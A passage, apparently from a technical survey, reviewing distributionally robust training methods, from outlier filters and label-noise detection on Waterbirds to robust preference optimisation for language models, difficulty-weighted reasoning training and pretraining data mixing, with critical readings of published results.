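With clean labels, the chi-square method did better on the rare class than ordinary training, but with noisy labels it did much worse. Reshuffling harms the rare class most, leaving about 29% of the sequences with the rare label mislabelled, compared with 1.4% of those with the common label. A method that favours the rare class therefore also favours most of the errors, unless something limits their influence within the class.

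Asadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, later proved error bounds for negative tilts that hold even if the losses have infinite variance, and used these bounds to choose t from the data.

### A filter for the Dirichlet process loss

The Dirichlet process criterion has a milder form of the same weakness, so Bariletto and colleagues added a filter modelled on the one in *DORO*. Before each step, the filter ranks the training cases in the current random distribution by loss, drops the share with the highest losses and rescales the weights of the rest. It never drops the imagined cases that come from the prior guess.

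They tested the filter on their earlier regression simulation, but generated five of the 100 training cases from a different relationship, with every coefficient set to −10. The filter dropped 10% of the cases, twice the true share of outliers. Over 200 simulated samples, robust training without the filter did worse than even ordinary least squares. With the filter, its average error was lower than that of both least squares and ridge regression, and its error varied less across samples than it did without the filter.

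These outliers are unusually easy to find. In the published design, their outcomes are typically about 150 times as large as those of valid cases, so a simple plot would show nearly all of them. The experiment also compares filtered robust training with unfiltered ridge regression. Filtered ridge regression might have done just as well, which would mean the improvement came entirely from the filter rather than from ambiguity aversion.

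### Bad data now and a different distribution later

Outliers cause a different problem for Wasserstein balls. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) points out that the ball must be very large to contain the true distribution, because moving outliers back to where they belong adds so much to the distance. If 1% of records are wrong by 500 units, the radius has to be at least 5 even if all the other records are perfect. For a linear model with absolute loss, that means a penalty of five times the norm of the coefficients, which could easily shrink them to zero. The paper proposes an "unbalanced" distance, which allows some probability to be removed or added instead of moved.

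*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* objects to an earlier method of this kind. Suppose five of 100 cases have wrong labels, and the set allows the removal of any 5% of the sample. The worst case removes the five cases with the lowest losses, so the wrong labels stay and their weight rises from 5% to 5.3%. The paper also notes that the *DORO* algorithm comes with no proof that it finds the model its theory describes.

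Its own method addresses later shift and corrupted data separately. For linear models and losses with a bounded slope, it uses the usual Wasserstein norm penalty to protect against later shift. To limit the effect of corrupted data, it replaces certain averages of the inputs with robust estimates that a few extreme cases cannot change much. If the clean inputs have bounded variance and the sample is large enough, the resulting error in the robust score is at most proportional to the square root of the fraction of data that is corrupted.

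Such a guarantee cannot protect a group smaller than the share of data that may be corrupt. If a hospital supplies 3% of the records and up to 5% may be wrong, the sample alone cannot rule out that all of the hospital's records are wrong.

### Telling rare cases from wrong ones

If 10% of the labels in the Waterbirds training data are flipped at random, about 350 landbirds on land are mislabeled as waterbirds, while about 50 real waterbirds on land are labeled correctly. A network that relies on the background has a high loss on both groups. Giving these images more weight mostly trains the network on wrong labels, but discarding them also removes the rare waterbirds on land. Telling the two groups apart requires information beyond the current loss.

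Knowing who supplied each label can help distinguish wrong labels from rare images. An unreliable annotator has high losses across many images, whereas a high loss on one rare image is weak evidence that its annotator is unreliable. Li and colleagues simulated 100 annotators for a set of images, 20 of them always right and 80 labelling at random. Applying a negative tilt to each annotator's average loss gave an accuracy of 82.5%, about the same as removing the unreliable annotators.

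How quickly a network forgets a case can also help distinguish wrong labels from rare cases. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a network on half of the data until its predictions matched every label, then continued on the other half and recorded when it forgot each of the original cases. It forgot wrong labels quickly and rare cases slowly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 10% of the labels wrong, this measure ranked a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 94% of the time. Measures from the first round of training did so between 58% and 90% of the time.

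Even this signal can misidentify the cases that matter most. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, the images it forgot earliest included horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds. Like waterbirds on land, these are valid images that contradict a misleading cue.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) looks instead for cases whose classification by a fully trained network could easily change. Without using group labels, its method flagged 70% of the images in the two rare groups of Waterbirds, but 63% of all the images it flagged belonged to the common groups.

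The strongest results under label noise come from methods that use a small set of trustworthy cases. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) build a reference set that favours rare groups from validation images with correct labels and known groups. For each label, they match the training images to the reference images so that the total difference between their features, taken from a pretrained network, is as small as possible. A training image gets a low weight if giving it more weight would raise this total. A landbird labelled "waterbird" looks unlike the real waterbirds in the reference set, so it gets a low weight whatever its loss. The network then trains once with these fixed weights.

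The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) on Waterbirds as the share of flipped training labels rises. The middle method corrects labels by comparing each image with its nearest neighbours.

| Flipped labels | Group DRO | Neighbour correction | Transport weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| 10% | 72.9 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| 20% | 54.3 | 74.7 | 87.9 |
| 30% | 52.2 | 68.9 | 85.3 |

When Jo and colleagues flipped 60% of the labels in only the rare groups, neighbour correction fell to 7.5%, since most of a rare image's neighbours may then have wrong labels too. The transport weights still gave 78.3%.

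The comparison under label noise does not include a simple alternative, refitting the network's last layer on the clean validation images alone. The method depends on how well those images represent the groups. If a group has no validation images, its training cases have nothing suitable to match, and Jo and colleagues leave that problem open.

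## Preference and reasoning training for language models

Labels are especially unreliable when they record opinions. To adapt language models to users, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Predicting that choice is a classification problem with a logistic loss, so the robust methods from earlier sections also apply. In some experiments these methods have raised accuracy for the worst-served group, but there is little evidence from repeated training runs that they make results less variable.

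### Predicting which answer a person prefers

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then

1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

If the person chose y₁, the log loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), as in logistic regression. The older approach trains a separate model to produce the scores. It then uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make the language model give high-scoring answers while keeping it close to a reference model.

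Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate scoring model. For any scores, the language model that best balances high scores against closeness to the reference satisfies

r(x, y) = γ log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, and γ sets how strongly to penalise departures from the reference. The last term cancels when we subtract one score from the other. If y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one, the DPO loss is therefore log(1 + e^(−m)) with

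m = γ [log(π_θ(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − log(π_θ(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x))].

Training starts at the reference model, where m is 0 and the loss is 0.693. With γ = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one raises m to 0.14 and lowers the loss to 0.626. The loss keeps falling as m grows, so ordinary DPO rewards greater certainty, even about choices that people made carelessly.

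### Whose preferences?

Ordinary DPO averages the loss over all comparisons, so the population that supplied the most data has the most influence. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead applies group DRO, giving more weight to populations with a high accumulated loss. It also adds the population's name to the prompt.

In a hypothetical dataset, country A supplies 80% of the comparisons and country B supplies the rest. In A, 90% of people prefer the first of two answers, while in B, 90% prefer the second. Without the country's name in the prompt, a model trained in the ordinary way predicts a 74% chance that a person will choose the first answer, for a log loss of 0.41 in A and 1.24 in B. A model trained with group DRO predicts 50%, for a loss of 0.69 in both. With the name in the prompt, a flexible model can predict 90% for A and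 10% for B. The loss is then 0.33 in each country, the lowest possible, so reweighting helps only where the model falls short of these predictions.

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. They used a squared loss that aims for a fixed margin, which limits overconfidence. Averaged over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy in the worst country, and a smaller gap between the best and worst countries. But the preferred answer in each comparison was the most popular one in that country, so the results don't cover minorities within a country.

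In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, repeated with 20 random seeds, the robust method also had the lowest worst-group loss. Its lead over simple weighting by group size was small when the groups differed only in size. The researchers expect no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally difficult, and they warn that average performance may suffer. They include error bars for the simulations but draw no conclusions about whether the method makes worst-group results less variable.

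### Reweighting or moving single comparisons

Without named groups, the ambiguity set can cover the whole distribution of prompts, answers and labels. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, tried two such sets. The relative-entropy version gives each comparison a weight proportional to exp(δℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is its DPO loss. The Wasserstein version lets comparisons move, which the researchers approximate by adding

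ε × √(mean squared length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input).

For a linear model with absolute loss, this gradient has the same length as the coefficient vector, so the penalty is the usual norm of the coefficients. Moving a piece of text, however, requires a measure of distance, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this measure may not match what people consider similar.

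In one test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on artificial preferences that mostly favoured expressions of fear, then gradually shifted the test preferences towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training preferences but got worse as the two diverged, while both robust versions stayed fairly level. They also trained three sizes of LLaMA model on preferences from an automatic scorer and tested them on a public benchmark set. The table gives scores in per cent, with averages calculated from the rounded published figures.

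| Model | Training | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Ordinary | 48 | 8 | 35 | 28 |
| | Relative entropy, δ = 20 | 56 | 8 | 32 | 29 |
| | Wasserstein | 52 | 9 | 34 | 29 |
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 55 | 8 | 36 | 33 |
| | Relative entropy, δ = 200 | 74 | 19 | 35 | 39 |
| | Wasserstein | 62 | 6 | 36 | 34 |
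| 8 billion | Ordinary | 62 | 3 | 44 | 37 |
| | Relative entropy, δ = 100 | 75 | 22 | 36 | 42 |

The large gains come with losses in multistep reasoning, and the baseline looks weak because the largest ordinary model has the lowest mathematics score. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO on different data. It scored 75.4% for following instructions, 19.5% for mathematics and 38.0% for multistep reasoning, almost the same as the robust model in the table. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from an ordinary training run that went badly. The table also gives only a single score for each entry, with no measure of spread across runs.

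The values of δ are very large. At δ = 100, a comparison with a loss of 0.8 has 22,000 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.7. Applied as published, the formula would soon put nearly all the weight on the comparison with the highest loss in each batch, which is also the one most likely to be mislabeled.

Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the robust parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for the robust version and four times as much for the ordinary one. The researchers attribute the difference to the difficulty of analyzing the robust version and leave open whether a better rate is possible.

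### Making only the labels uncertain

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, consider sets over the whole distribution too cautious, because the worst case can put weight on prompts that hardly anyone would write. Developers can learn about prompts and answers by collecting more of them, they argue, but people's judgements stay noisy. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the prompts and answers fixed. If the estimated probability that a person prefers the first answer is q, they allow any probability p with

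(p − q)² ≤ εq(1 − q)

and use the one that gives the model the highest loss. For q = 0.70 and ε = 0.04, the worst case for a model that favours the first answer is p = 0.61, so training aims for a prediction of 61% instead of 70%. The shift is largest when q is near one half and vanishes as the labels become unanimous. Finding p takes one line of arithmetic, so the method adds almost no computation.

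If q is only a rough estimate, this caution can be useful. But if exactly 70% of people prefer the first answer, 70% is the correct prediction and 61% is an error. In economists' terms, disagreement among people is risk, and only uncertainty about how much they disagree is ambiguity.

Kim and colleagues apply their method to a health programme for mothers in India, run by the nonprofit ARMMAN, whose staff can make only a limited number of phone calls each week. A language model turns goals such as "prioritize older individuals" into a formula for choosing whom to call. In simulations of this task and on a standard preference dataset, they found their method more robust to noisy labels than ordinary DPO and earlier robust versions of DPO.

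Other researchers treat different parts of the data as uncertain. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* considers shifts in the prompts, while Wu, Qian and Liu (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, consider errors in rankings of several answers. The worst-case ranking is the reverse of the model's own, so it can be found for five answers by sorting them instead of checking all 120 orders. Wu and colleagues report that their method largely preserved performance with clean labels and improved it with noisy ones.

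### Repeated runs on two small models

In October 2026, Jian and Yang compared these ideas on a common test and reported the spread over three training runs. They again used artificial preferences about fear and anger, with six groups that a clustering algorithm found in the prompts and answers. The combined shift changed the proportions of the groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, and moved the preferences from mainly fear to mainly anger.

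Their own method combines group weights, small shifts in the prompts' numerical representations, and uncertain labels. It assumes that up to a fraction ε of the labels may be wrong, which adds ε × max(0, m) to the loss. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1, which is 95% for ε = 0.05. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over the runs.

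| Model | Training | No shift, average | No shift, worst group | Combined shift, average | Combined shift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | Ordinary | 86.9 ± 0.3 | 77.8 ± 0.9 | 82.6 ± 0.9 | 76.4 ± 0.5 |
| | Wasserstein | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 84.1 ± 1.2 | 84.2 ± 0.3 | 78.8 ± 1.1 |
| | Group weights | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 77.3 ± 1.5 | 82.1 ± 0.2 | 76.1 ± 0.9 |
| | All three parts | 87.0 ± 0.7 | 85.1 ± 0.2 | 85.3 ± 0.8 | 79.9 ± 1.8 |
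| LLaMA, 1 billion | Ordinary | 88.8 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.2 | 87.4 ± 0.7 | 82.6 ± 0.9 |
| | Wasserstein | 87.5 ± 1.0 | 84.2 ± 1.8 | 86.7 ± 1.3 | 81.2 ± 1.0 |
| | Group weights | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 87.0 ± 0.7 | 87.5 ± 0.4 | 82.9 ± 0.5 |

The full comparison has ten accuracy measures for each model, from five test conditions. Xu and colleagues' Wasserstein version of DPO beat ordinary DPO on nine of them with Qwen but lost on nine with LLaMA, so a developer who tested only one model would reach the wrong conclusion about the other. Group weights made little difference to worst-group accuracy on Qwen, raising it by about one point in three of the five conditions and lowering it by half a point or less in the other two.

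The robust versions' results were not less variable either. The Wasserstein version had the larger standard deviation on 13 of the 20 measures across both models, and the three-part method did on 7 of 10 on Qwen. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and the measures are not independent. The runs differ in their random seeds, so the standard deviations reflect variability across training runs, not across training samples.

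Jian and Yang also flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels. When they chose the labels at random, a method designed for random flips did best. Their label penalty did best at the higher flip rates when they flipped the labels of the clearest comparisons instead.

### Reasoning problems grouped by difficulty

Reinforcement learning also teaches language models to solve mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the better attempts in that group more likely. The method calculates a value for each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, a single correct attempt out of four gets a value of 1.73 and the others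 get −0.58 each. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, use group DRO to direct training towards more useful problems. They track how often at least one of eight attempts at each problem succeeds, and sort the problems into ten bins by this rate. A problem changes bins as the model improves, but only after its rate has crossed the boundary by a margin, so that chance alone does not keep moving it back and forth.

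One version changes the weight of each bin. It keeps a running average S of the bin's loss and multiplies the values of the attempts by exp(0.65S), up to a maximum of 15. A bin whose average is higher by 1 therefore counts 1.9 times as much. The other version changes the number of attempts per problem, keeping the average at four. In theory, each problem's number of attempts should be proportional to the standard deviation of the learning signal from one attempt. If half the problems have a standard deviation three times that of the rest, they should get six attempts each and the others two. This reduces sampling variance by 20% compared with four attempts for every problem.

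Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 14,100 mathematics problems. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, and on the harder AIME competition. The last column gives the share of benchmark problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts.

| Model | Training | MATH 500 | AIME | One of eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | Ordinary | 50.6 | 5.4 | 50.7 |
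| | Weighted bins | 63.2 | 6.9 | 55.7 |
| | Varied attempts | 64.0 | 7.5 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | Ordinary | 72.1 | 11.3 | 56.3 |
| | Weighted bins | 75.8 | 12.9 | 63.7 |
| | Varied attempts | 75.2 | 14.0 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | Ordinary | 73.5 | 14.4 | 62.0 |
| | Weighted bins | 76.2 | 16.0 | 67.6 |
| | Varied attempts | 77.9 | 15.6 | 67.8 |

Both versions raised average accuracy for every model on all six benchmarks in the paper, so there is no sign here of the usual trade-off. The main results do not include worst-group accuracy. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, it was 33.9% with ordinary training, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with the new weights.

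None of these figures includes the spread across training runs. The main table also reports each run at its best checkpoint, which favours a method whose accuracy fluctuates more during training. The number of attempts stays the same on average, but the extra bookkeeping takes time. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the step that calculates the values of the attempts took 0.36 seconds with weighted bins and 0.45 with varied attempts, up from 0.04.

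The weighted version also probably does not work by preparing for the worst case. Early in training, it gave more weight to problems that the model solved more often than average, not to those it never solved. The published loss does not directly measure difficulty, because the values of the attempts at one problem add up to zero. At the start of an update, the loss is therefore zero for easy and hard problems alike, apart from a small penalty for departing from the original model. The gains may instead come from a better order of practice, with less time spent on problems already solved and more on those within reach.

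Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, reweight parts of an answer instead of whole problems, giving more influence to stretches with a high loss. They report gains of 4.4 percentage points on MATH-500 and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, over the corresponding ordinary method. These gains in average scores don't show that variability fell.

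### Choosing pretraining data

In pretraining, when a model first learns from large collections of text, the counterpart of unsolvable problems is text that is inherently hard to predict. A plain worst-case rule could spend most of the training on such text, even though the model has little more to learn from it. DoReMi, a 2023 method, therefore compares the model's loss on each source with a reference model's loss on the same source. If the reference model has a loss of 3.0 on poetry and 1.0 on computer code, and the current model has losses of 3.1 and 1.5, poetry has the higher loss but code has more room for improvement.

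*Data Mixing Agent* (2025) describes how developers first train the reference model on an initial mixture of sources, then train a second model with group DRO to find better proportions for the final model. Those proportions are the average of the source weights over the second model's training. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) notes that these weights can swing widely during training, so finding a stable mixture may require a large part of the data and a prohibitive amount of computation.

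Penalizing extreme weights is one way to limit such swings. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) tries this in what it calls a preliminary exploration, continuing the pretraining of a 1.3-billion-parameter LLaMA model. It measures average accuracy across tasks during training, which cannot show whether the model improved on its weakest source or whether another run would choose the same mixture.
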